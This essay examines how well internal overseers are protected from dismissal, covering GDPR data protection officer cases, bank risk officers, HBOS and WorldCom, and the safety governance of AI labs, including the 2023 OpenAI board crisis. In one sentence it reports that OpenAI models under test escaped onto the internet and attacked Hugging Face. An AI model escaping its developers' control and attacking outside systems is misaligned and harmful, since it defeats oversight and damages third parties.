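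Two German companies challenged these rules, and the cases reached the EU's Court of Justice. The first, Leistritz, made the lawyer who headed its legal team its data protection officer in February 2018. In July it gave the lawyer notice, saying it was moving its legal and data protection work to an outside firm. German courts held that a reorganisation was not a serious enough reason for dismissal. Leistritz argued that the GDPR protects data protection officers only from dismissal for doing their job, and that Germany had no right to go further.

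The Court of Justice ruled against Leistritz in June 2022. It reasoned that the GDPR protects the officer's independence but does not regulate employment contracts in general, so member states may protect officers more strongly, provided they do not defeat the purpose of the GDPR. A national rule would defeat that purpose if it stopped a company from dismissing an officer who no longer had the necessary skills or did not do the job properly.

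Gesell rejected the abolition of Cox's office partly because he found it a ruse, but the German courts did not need to decide whether Leistritz was sincere about its reorganisation. That is a considerable advantage for an overseer, because companies reorganise often and a bad motive is hard to prove. However, a company that closes a department for an honest reason may have to keep employing someone it no longer needs.

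The second case, decided in February 2023, concerned X-FAB Dresden, a chip manufacturer. Its data protection officer also chaired the works council, the elected body that represents the staff. The data protection authority of the state of Thuringia wanted him removed as data protection officer. The company removed him, and he sued to keep the post.

The Court of Justice confirmed that Germany may require a serious reason for removing a data protection officer from the post, as well as for ending their employment. It also held that an officer has a conflict of interest if their other duties involve deciding why and how the organisation uses personal data, because the officer would then be checking their own decisions. The court left it to German judges to apply this test. In June 2023 Germany's Federal Labour Court held that chairing the works council is typically incompatible with the post,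 and that X-FAB had been entitled to remove its officer.

A lab could run into the same problem if its safety officer also decides which models to release. Strong removal protection would then shield the officer from scrutiny of their own executive decisions. The chief executive could also remove an overseer by assigning them a conflicting duty and then citing the conflict. A well-drafted charter would bar the officer from taking on such a duty.

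### What the studies of bank risk officers found

We can't tell from these rules whether protected officers make a company safer. Most of the available evidence comes from banks and concerns officers' standing rather than their protection from dismissal.

Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013) scored the strength and independence of risk management at more than 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies. The score reflected whether a company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Companies that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares were less prone to extreme falls. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year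 was associated with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

*Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), by Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid, compared American banks' share returns and profitability during the crisis. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than those whose officer reported to the chief executive or another manager. This finding is closer to the question of who controls the overseer, but a reporting line is not a rule about dismissal.

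By contrast, in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), the sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin found that large American banks that appointed chief risk officers went on to hold more of the new, riskier kinds of derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets). They suggest that many of these officers saw their job as getting the best return for a given amount of risk. Having an expert in charge of risk may also have made other executives feel less need to be careful. These findings are compatible with the earlier ones, since a bank can appoint a risk officer without giving that officer real power.

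None of these studies can establish that a powerful risk officer caused a bank to take less risk, because cautious directors may both promote the risk officer and turn down dangerous loans. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this by comparing companies with themselves over time and using earlier scores to predict later risk. That rules out some explanations, but a board that became more cautious could have promoted the risk officer first and reduced risk later. Their index also combines several features into one score, so even with a reliable estimate of its effect, a lab could not work out how much a removal rule alone would help.

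A direct test would compare similar banks with and without removal protection, but Europe's rule makes that comparison hard because it covers all banks at once. Researchers may also miss the cases in which protection works best, since a chief executive who decides against dismissing a risk officer because the board would refuse usually leaves no event to count.

### HBOS, Silicon Valley Bank and WorldCom

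Individual cases show how a risk officer can lose a dispute, though they are a poor guide to how often it happens. By his own account, Paul Moore, the head of regulatory risk at the large British bank HBOS, warned in 2004 that its sales culture was out of balance with its controls. The chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him late that year in what the bank described as a reorganisation, and gave the enlarged risk job to an executive from sales. Moore brought a legal claim, which HBOS settled.

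HBOS denied that it had dismissed Moore for his warnings. The accounting firm KPMG investigated his allegations for the bank and largely supported its position. KPMG was also the bank's outside auditor, so it already had a business relationship with the people it was judging. In 2008 HBOS came close to collapse and needed a takeover by Lloyds TSB and a large amount of public money. Moore gave his account to a parliamentary committee in February 2009. By then Crosby was deputy chairman of the Financial Services Authority, the regulator that had supervised HBOS, and he resigned within days.

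Later that year, an official review of bank governance led by David Walker recommended that removing a chief risk officer should require the board's prior agreement. Such a rule might not have saved Moore's job, because the bank was satisfied with KPMG's report and its directors might well have approved his dismissal. It is even less certain that keeping him would have saved HBOS, because his warnings were largely about pressure to sell products to ordinary customers, whereas the bank's heaviest losses came from lending to companies.

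The chief risk officer of Silicon Valley Bank in California gave up the role in April 2022, and the bank did not have a permanent successor until around the end of the year. Federal Reserve rules required a company of its size to have a chief risk officer. The bank failed in March 2023, after rising interest rates had reduced the value of its investments and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Protecting an officer from removal does not help while the post is empty, so a charter could name a deputy who takes over automatically, with the same protection, and set a deadline for filling the post.

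In the same month that the officer stepped down, the bank changed an assumption about how long customers would leave their money on deposit, which made its exposure to interest rates look smaller. The bank had already been breaching its own limits on that exposure, on and off, since 2017, before the post became vacant. The Federal Reserve's review of the collapse identified failures of both governance and risk management, according to a 2023 proposal by the FDIC, the agency that insures American bank deposits. The vacancy was probably as much a result of these failures as a cause of them.

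WorldCom is the best-known case of an internal overseer who succeeded against a superior. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, its head of internal audit, was examining how the company had recorded billions of dollars of spending. Scott Sullivan, the finance chief, who supervised her day to day, asked her to delay the audit. She continued and took the matter to the chairman of the audit committee. Her team found that the company had booked about $3.8 billion of ordinary costs as investments, which inflated its profits. The board dismissed Sullivan that June.

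Cooper did this before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act existed. She had a second reporting line to directors who could overrule her boss, and her team had access to the accounting records that contained the evidence. The outside auditor could also check what she was investigating, and securities regulators would punish it. A safety officer with the same reporting line might still find it harder to persuade directors, because whether a chief executive misjudged or misdescribed a model's dangers is seldom as clear as a false entry in the accounts.

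### The supervisor behind the bank rules

A bank's directors also have to answer to a supervisor if they fail to protect the head of risk. The OCC adopted its heightened standards in 2014 under a federal statute that makes them enforceable. If a bank falls short, the OCC can demand a plan to fix the problem, and can issue a binding order if the bank does not produce the plan or carry it out. OCC examiners may look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. A dismissed risk officer can tell the examiners what happened, and they can then obtain records the officer can no longer access.

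In December 2025 the OCC proposed in the Federal Register (2025) to reduce this pressure by applying the heightened standards only to banks with at least $700 billion in assets, instead of $50 billion. It criticized the standards' "extreme prescriptiveness" and argued that the burden may be justified only for the largest and most complex banks. Smaller banks, it said, could then design arrangements that suit them, and their staff could spend more time on the bank's strategy. According to KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026), the change would cut the number of banks covered from 38 to 8. The proposal was not among the final rules the OCC (2026) had listed by early September.

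The OCC's complaint is partly justified. The standards make many detailed demands on boards, and a director who spends a meeting approving paperwork has less time to ask about a dangerous loan. But approving dismissals is one of the less time-consuming requirements, since banks rarely change their head of risk. The proposal would remove it for the smaller banks along with the rest of the standards.

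In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC adopted a rule that narrows what examiners can demand, according to the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). An examiner can now formally require a bank to fix a weakness only if the weakness breaks a banking law or regulation, or if it has done or could reasonably be expected to do material harm to the bank's finances or the deposit insurance fund. For lesser weaknesses, the examiner can offer an observation, which the bank need not show to its board. The agencies want examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

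A risk officer's independence is largely a matter of policy and process, and it matters most before losses appear. Examiners may have good reason to concentrate on large losses, because these destroy banks. But if a chief executive gradually cut the risk officer out of meetings, an examiner might struggle to show in time that this threatened the bank's finances. In September the head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould, also limited the number of days examiners can spend at the banks they oversee (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*), so they will have fewer chances to notice if a risk officer is being sidelined.

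If the higher threshold takes effect, the 30 banks no longer covered could still require their board's approval before dismissing the head of risk. Some probably would, since the procedure is already in place. But it would then generally be the bank's own rule, and the directors could repeal it when they wanted to remove the officer.

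## What AI labs' own rules give their safety officers

No law requires an AI lab to ask its board before dismissing its safety officer, a position those smaller banks may also reach. The officer therefore depends mostly on rules that the company wrote and can rewrite. Anthropic and OpenAI have published a good deal about theirs. At both companies, the bodies above the chief executive have much stronger written powers than the employees below.

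### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's safety officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer, carries out the company's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under the version that took effect on July 8, the officer approves relevant decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts, makes sure the work has enough resources, interprets the policy and handles reports of violations.

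The governance section that lists these duties does not name the officer. It does not state who appoints them, who can dismiss them and for what reasons, or how long they serve, and it gives them no right to demand records. Unless a contract or another company rule limits dismissal, an officer in San Francisco works at will.

Anthropic gave the safety officer's post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, in October 2024, according to the website AI Productivity. A co-founder needs a charter less than a hired officer does, because the company could hardly dismiss him without a public quarrel. But if Kaplan still holds the post, he is poorly placed to investigate the chief executive, Dario Amodei, because they built the company together and a scandal about Amodei would cost Kaplan a lot of money. Each founder owned about 240 million shares when Anthropic filed to go public,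 according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

The officer also helps make the decisions that an inquiry might examine. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it is going ahead with them. The chief executive and the officer give final approval to the report and decide together how it should affect the release of models. If the chief executive had pushed through a bad decision, the officer would normally have approved it too. This is the same conflict of interest for which X-FAB's data protection officer was removed from his post.

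Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they like, to the officer or to at least one executive who does not work under the officer. When the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The governance section has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive, who is probably the boss of all the usual recipients. Staff may have other routes, because in March Anthropic (2026) also posted a separate policy that expanded the channels for such reports.

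Anthropic promises its directors quarterly updates on all reports, substantiated or not, and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk, so they should eventually hear of any complaint. It also promises to investigate promptly and to protect the person who complained. But the policy does not assign the investigation to anyone, so an executive close to Amodei could run an inquiry into him.

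Some of the policy's other provisions would help an investigator more because they give the evidence to many people, whereas Nixon's White House held the only copy of its tapes. At least 200 employees receive each Risk Report without redactions, and the directors receive it along with staff criticisms of the draft. A chief executive who wanted to give the board a softened account of a dangerous test would therefore have to contradict a document that at least 200 colleagues had received.

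Anthropic also plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development work once its models can automate AI research, and to have AI search them for concerning behaviour, including by human insiders. Such logs could reveal who had overridden a safeguard, provided the chief executive could not restrict or delete them. Anthropic discusses controls strong enough to stop even a chief executive from getting around the rules on using models internally, but lists them among its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to follow alone.

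Anthropic's chief executive and safety officer propose changes to its policy, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. If the two must propose changes jointly, the officer could block a change by refusing to propose it, at least until the company appointed a new officer. Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, so any protection found only there could disappear quickly.

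### The trust above Anthropic's board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is Anthropic's main check on its own leadership. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article by the company's outside lawyers in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a public mission against profit. The trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed with regulators to sell shares to the public, confirms that the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors.

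The trustees therefore have power over the directors, who have power over Amodei. The filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so they cannot open an inquiry into him themselves, but they could replace directors who refused to open one. Like Congress's power to impeach a president, this power is drastic, slow, and useful only if its holders find out that something is wrong.

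The 2026 versions of the safety policy give the trustees more ways to get information. They receive every Risk Report and regular briefings, and since April they have been able to demand an outside review of a report and veto the company's choice of reviewer. The trustees and the board must also both approve a report when Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the ground that its own models add little to existing risk, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

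In October 2026 the trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. The complaint is fair when it comes to judging a model's dangers, but it matters less for an inquiry into an executive, because a trustee can ask whether the board saw the same test results as the staff without understanding the test.

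The board would still have to approve an inquiry. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board's seven seats as of early October, before the company filed to sell shares. The trust had filled three of its four seats, with Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. Amodei and his sister Daniela held two, and Yasmin Razavi held one for investors. With one seat empty, the board could split three to three, and Amodei, as chief executive, had the power to break a tie. He might therefore have been able to cast the deciding vote on whether to investigate himself, though a Delaware judge would scrutinize such a vote, and the trustees could have prevented it by filling their empty seat.

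Daniela Amodei is Anthropic's president and chairs its board. Delaware judges have treated a long friendship as a conflict of interest, so she could hardly sit on a special committee investigating her brother, the chief executive. The committee's members would have to come mainly from the directors the trust appoints.

The October filing also set out a plan to give the founders more formal power. Just before completing the share sale, Anthropic would issue a special share to a company owned by the seven co-founders. The share would carry 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Dario Amodei could not cast those votes alone. If most of the founders could not agree, the votes would follow those of the public shareholders. The share would lapse once fewer than three founders had remained for 90 days.

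The founders' share would not carry the right to elect the trust's directors. But employees would get another special class of shares that votes on a few matters, and Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Staff could then have the deciding vote in a fight between the trustees and Amodei, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff sided strongly with their chief executive against the board. The trust's agreement is not public, according to loops, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how secure the trustees are.

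Anthropic describes itself as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules because its founders would hold most of the votes. Such a company doesn't need a majority of independent directors, but it still needs an independent audit committee, which could hire its own lawyers to look into the accounts.

### OpenAI's committees and its promises to two states

OpenAI has divided the work of its safety officer among a committee of staff, a committee of directors and several team leaders. The staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews evidence about a model's dangers and recommends safeguards. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, the chief executive or someone he designates can accept or reject the group's advice.

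The group's leadership rotates every year. A spokesperson told Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* that one-year terms balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with fresh perspectives. They probably do, but they also let management replace a chair it finds difficult without dismissing anyone. When Obsolete reported on the group in 2025, its chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, and the framework did not name the other members.

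The directors' committee has much more authority. OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to advise the board on critical safety decisions, and its first members included the chief executive, Sam Altman. That September, OpenAI announced that Altman had left the committee and that Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it. OpenAI declined to comment when Obsolete asked about Altman's departure. The 2025 framework lets the committee demand reports and information from management, and the board can reverse management's decisions.

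In October 2025 the committee also gained outside backing. OpenAI, which a nonprofit controls, wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, could have gone to court to stop it. They agreed not to object in return for a set of undertakings. The summary that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published includes these:

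- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and can require safeguards or stop a model's release.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company but may observe its board meetings and receive information about safety.
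- OpenAI must give Jennings advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The chair's observer seat is especially useful for checking on a chief executive because it lets Kolter hear what Altman tells the company's directors and compare it with what the safety staff have told the committee. The attorneys general could also investigate and sue if OpenAI broke its undertakings, and Altman cannot dismiss them, just as Nixon could not dismiss the courts.

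But Altman sits on the Foundation's board as well as the company's, and the undertakings required only that at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, stay off the company's board. Most of the directors above Kolter could therefore also serve with Altman on the company's board. The committee's remit covers safety processes and the release of models, so it could reasonably ask whether Altman had overruled a test result, but the full board would have to handle a suspicion that he had misled the directors about something else.

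### The break-up of the Preparedness team

The Preparedness team did the risk assessments that these committees relied on. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denies this, but the two accounts differ less than they appear to. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI does not dispute that senior staff in existing teams now handle subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

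OpenAI said it did this to streamline before a planned share sale. Altman had been telling staff to drop what he called side quests. Critics thought the timing was terrible because OpenAI had learned a few weeks earlier that models it was testing had escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Jan Leike, who led an earlier OpenAI safety team that the company dissolved in 2024, told the Financial Times that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favour of shiny products. TNW itself objected that no single team now sees the whole picture.

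There is a reasonable case for the change. Specialists who sit with the engineers can catch problems earlier than a central risk team, where people can file warnings and forget them. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The reorganisation also did not prevent OpenAI from slowing work on its next model in early August, because the model's hacking ability had reached the company's "critical" threshold.

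The change looks worse to someone investigating the chief executive. A specialist in biological risk can tell whether a test in that field was sound, but one team with all the results would more easily see a pattern of overruled results across several subjects. Looking for such patterns is now Jain's job. Her predecessor, Johannes Heidecke, left in July as OpenAI moved its safety staff back into its research division.

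OpenAI has changed its head of Preparedness three times, but no one has reported that it dismissed any of them. In July 2024 it moved Aleksander Mądry to work on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry was at one point the only person in a safety role who was "empowered at all". His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in 2025, apparently by choice, to become an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. He held the post for about five months and now studies AI that improves itself.

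A rule against dismissal would not have kept any of them in the post. A rule that also protected the post itself, like Germany's for data protection officers or the consent clause in Cox's charter, might have made the changes harder. OpenAI had no such restriction, so it could reorganise the team as an ordinary business decision.

The table compares the written rules at the two labs. The OpenAI answers come from the 2025 framework and the undertakings.

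| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can dismiss the officer? | Not stated in the safety policy | Management, for team leaders; the Foundation's board chooses the directors' committee |
| For what reasons? | Not stated, so ordinary employment law applies | The framework sets no limit for staff, so ordinary employment law applies |
| What records may they demand? | No stated right for the officer; the trustees receive Risk Reports and briefings | The directors' committee can demand information from management |
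| Who hears a complaint about the chief executive? | No special route in the safety policy; the board gets quarterly summaries of all complaints | The framework refers staff to a general policy on raising concerns |
| Who can change the rule? | The board, after consulting the trust | Management, for the framework; significant governance changes require notice to Delaware's attorney general |

### Labs where founders control the votes

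Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published safety frameworks in 2025 that leave decisions to internal councils, senior managers or designated "risk owners". None of the frameworks limits who may dismiss a safety officer or why, gives the officer a right to the chief executive's records, or sets up a special route for complaints about the chief executive. Each company can also change its own framework. An officer at any of the three companies would have to rely on the board, and the founders' votes limit what each board can do.

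Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman and chief executive and holds most of the shareholder votes, so directors who investigated him would be investigating the person who can replace them. Elon Musk has similar control over SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, but neither runs Alphabet or DeepMind. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has a boss at Google, so a complaint about him could go to people who do not depend on him. This makes the head of DeepMind the easiest of the three lab heads to investigate, even without a special rule.

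### The proposals for internal audit

An internal audit team could examine management decisions that it had no part in making. Schuett first set out the case for one at AI labs in 2023. He suggested that auditors could check whether a lab's precautions work and also serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. Staff could then complain about the chief executive to someone other than the chief executive's subordinates. Schuett warned that audits slow a company down, and that their usefulness depends on how well the auditors spot bad practice.

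In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues described three kinds of audit a lab could use. One covers a model's behaviour, another covers the systems around it, such as security and monitoring, and the third covers governance, which includes release decisions, the board's oversight and the controls on overriding a safeguard. Of the three, the governance audit would be the one to catch a chief executive who overruled a test result. They judge it the cheapest because it needs little specialist knowledge of AI, hardly delays a release and stays valid for longer than a test of a model.

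The lab's chief auditor would propose a plan of audits and the board would approve it, so the chief executive could not rule a subject out of scope. A yearly plan alone would be too slow. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so a lab might release three between audits. They therefore also consider quarterly, continuous and one-off reviews. An auditor would need a one-off review to follow up a sudden allegation.

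They also compare three ways to staff the work. An in-house team keeps secrets inside the company but works for it, while an outside firm is more independent but more likely to leak secrets. They see advantages in the third option, a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists. The auditor could then send an outside firm to interview the chief executive's staff, which would be less awkward than sending a colleague.

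A lab has good reason to limit access to its model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors different levels of access, time limits, or a secure room for examining sensitive material. These are sensible precautions, but a chief executive could also use security as an excuse to withhold evidence. Most of the evidence about an overruled test would be in minutes, messages and interviews, which rarely require access to the weights. A charter could therefore keep strict limits on technical secrets and give auditors a right to see everything else.

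Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone yet checks labs' governance in this way. Outside groups test particular models, and labs obtain security certificates, but neither would normally reveal whether a chief executive had misled the board. Anthropic's policy does provide for a yearly outside review of whether the company followed its main procedures. The review excludes the substance of decisions, so a reviewer could find that Amodei signed a Risk Report on time without asking whether he believed it.

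### What the EU and California require

The European Union has gone further than the United States in telling labs how to organise their safety work. Developers can use its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the governance rules, and Meta refused to sign.

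Commitment 8 of the Code requires a company to assign responsibility for overseeing its most serious risks, managing them, monitoring how well it manages them, and assuring the board that the process works. The executive in charge of monitoring may not also run the research or product development that creates the risk, so a chief science officer would be an odd choice. The Code suggests a head of internal audit for the assurance role but lets the company choose someone else. As Gomez and colleagues explain, the results have to reach the board or an equivalent body.

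The Code also requires companies to give these people enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. This addresses several ways a chief executive could otherwise undermine them. But the Code does not require the board to approve their dismissal, whereas European law requires this for a bank's head of risk. The Code forbids retaliation against workers who report serious risks to the authorities, but a monitor who had so far reported only to the board might not be protected.

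California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, describe the internal governance that ensures they carry it out, and follow what they have published. It leaves the design of that governance to the company and does not require a safety officer. Developers must also give staff an anonymous reporting channel and brief their officers and directors on the reports at least quarterly, leaving out any officer or director whom a report accuses, including the chief executive.

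The duty to follow a published framework may matter more for an internal overseer. In the tapes case, the Attorney General could have revoked a regulation, but it was binding until he did. SB 53 similarly makes a company's own published rules binding. If a lab's framework said that only the board could dismiss its safety officer, the company would seem to break state law if its chief executive dismissed the officer without the board. The lab could change the framework first, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

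The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which a large lab could easily afford, and only California's attorney general can seek it. A dismissed officer could not use this provision to get the job back. A promise to the officer that appeared only in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also might not count, because Anthropic documents its compliance with SB 53 separately.

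## OpenAI's board and Sam Altman, 2023 to 2024: investigating a chief executive from above

A lab's directors can investigate the chief executive without a charter, because the chief executive works for them. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors went further and dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

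Formally, the board was unusually strong. It belonged to the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's business, and investors had no seats on it, according to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. The directors' job was to represent the interests of "humanity". Three of the six were co-founders: Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

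### What the directors say they were not told

Toner has given the fullest account of the board's complaints. She testified that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. This was probably less serious than it sounds. In *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* (2024), Mowshowitz points out that the launch was quiet and that nobody foresaw the public's reaction. He thinks Altman should still have told the board, but he would not make much of it if it were an isolated lapse.

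Toner's other examples are more serious. In a 2024 podcast she said Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other companies. (OpenAI has said he held it in his own name only temporarily and had no financial interest in it.) She also said he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety procedures, so they could not judge how well the procedures worked. She accused him, too, of lying to other directors to push her off the board after she published a paper that criticised OpenAI. Mowshowitz considers this the worst of the allegations, because a chief executive who deceives directors to change who sits on the board is interfering with the body that supervises him.

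McCauley said in her deposition that OpenAI's structure worked only if its leaders kept the board informed. The Mendocino Voice (2026) quotes her saying the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Such doubts matter even if no single false statement was important, because part-time directors can't check everything themselves.

### Sutskever's memo

The directors got much of their evidence from two of Altman's subordinates. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* of October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He had not thought it feasible while most of the directors were obviously friendly with Altman, but then several of them left.

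Sutskever discussed his concerns with D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, who asked him for supporting screenshots. He wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever also wrote a second memo, about Brockman.

Sutskever sent the memo about Altman only to the three outside directors, using a form of disappearing email. He feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." Cox had needed a subpoena, but Sutskever and Murati already had access to internal company messages. Sutskever was also a director, so he could take the evidence to people with the power to act on it. An ordinary safety officer would not have had a board seat, and might not have had Murati's screenshots.

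The memo's weakness was that Sutskever had checked very little of it. For example, he accused Altman of lying to Murati about what a senior OpenAI lawyer, Jason Kwon, thought about sending the GPT-4 Turbo model to the company's deployment safety board. He had heard this from Murati and never asked Kwon. He also did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board. In another section, he alleged that Altman had subtly retaliated against Murati for her critical feedback. A colleague, Diane Yoon, had attended some of Altman and Murati's meetings, but Sutskever did not speak to her either.

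When OpenAI's lawyer asked him why he had not spoken to the people he named, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He had suggested in the memo that the directors might want to talk to some of them, but he did not know whether anyone had. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". This does not mean he had changed his mind about Altman or that Murati's account was false.

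Secrecy made it harder for the directors to check the memo. Each interview would have increased the chance that Altman would hear about the inquiry and organise against it. But without interviews, the directors could not know how much of the memo they could defend, and they had to be ready for a challenge as soon as they acted.

### Five days in November

On Friday, November 17, the four directors voted to dismiss Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They made Murati interim chief executive. Their public statement accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Brockman, who had not taken part in the decision, resigned as president the same day.

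The directors then persuaded almost no one whose support they needed. The dismissal "was not made in response to malfeasance", according to an internal memo to staff quoted in *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors and called the affair "amateur city", Courthouse News reported.

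By the weekend Murati was working to bring Altman back. On Sunday the board replaced her as chief executive with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a timeline of the crisis, Shear threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing.

Microsoft announced late on Sunday that Altman and Brockman would lead its new AI research team. Fortune (2023) reported that about 700 employees, most of OpenAI's staff, threatened on Monday to leave as well. Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

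In a meeting after the dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalls Toner replying that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Her remark caused outrage, but it made sense for a director whose duty was to humanity and not to shareholders, and directors who are willing to lose the company have no reason to give in to a threat to destroy it.

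The trouble with Toner's position was that OpenAI's work would probably have continued elsewhere. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, supplied its computing power and was offering its staff jobs. If they had all moved, they could have built much the same models under a board with no special duty to humanity. The directors also briefly discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever opposed it, and he recalls that the talks ended because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised.

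On Tuesday, November 21, the board agreed to rehire Altman. Sutskever supported this because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. "It was a Hail Mary," he testified, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman Day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026). Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a member. Microsoft got a non-voting observer. Altman did not immediately get his seat back, and the new board promised an independent review.

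### The law behind a board inquiry

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware company, so the directors on the old board had a far stronger right to see its records than any safety officer would have. They could have asked for Altman's messages about GPT-4 Turbo and gone to court if the company refused.

But Altman was a director too, with the same right. Delaware courts generally treat all the directors as joint clients of the company's lawyers, so a majority cannot simply take legal advice in the company's name and hide it from a colleague. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the Delaware Court of Chancery described three exceptions:

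1. The directors have agreed in advance to limit who sees what.
2. The board has openly formed a special committee, which may hire its own lawyers and keep their advice from the other directors.
3. The director and the rest of the board have become such clear opponents that the director can no longer reasonably expect the company's lawyers to be acting for them.

The second exception is the safest for investigating a chief executive who sits on the board, but the board must act openly. The four directors had enough votes to create a committee and could have given it lawyers, a budget and an order to preserve documents. But Altman would then have known he was under investigation, and Sutskever was trying to keep that from him. The third exception would have let the directors keep some advice secret without a committee, but they would have had to guess when the dispute had become hostile enough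 to satisfy a court.

Companies also have attorney-client privilege, the right to keep confidential communications with their lawyers out of court. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that this can cover what employees tell a company's lawyers during an internal investigation. The privilege belongs to the company because the company is the client. If a chief executive confesses something in such an interview, the company can disclose it even if the chief executive objects. Lawyers normally warn witnesses about this before the interview.

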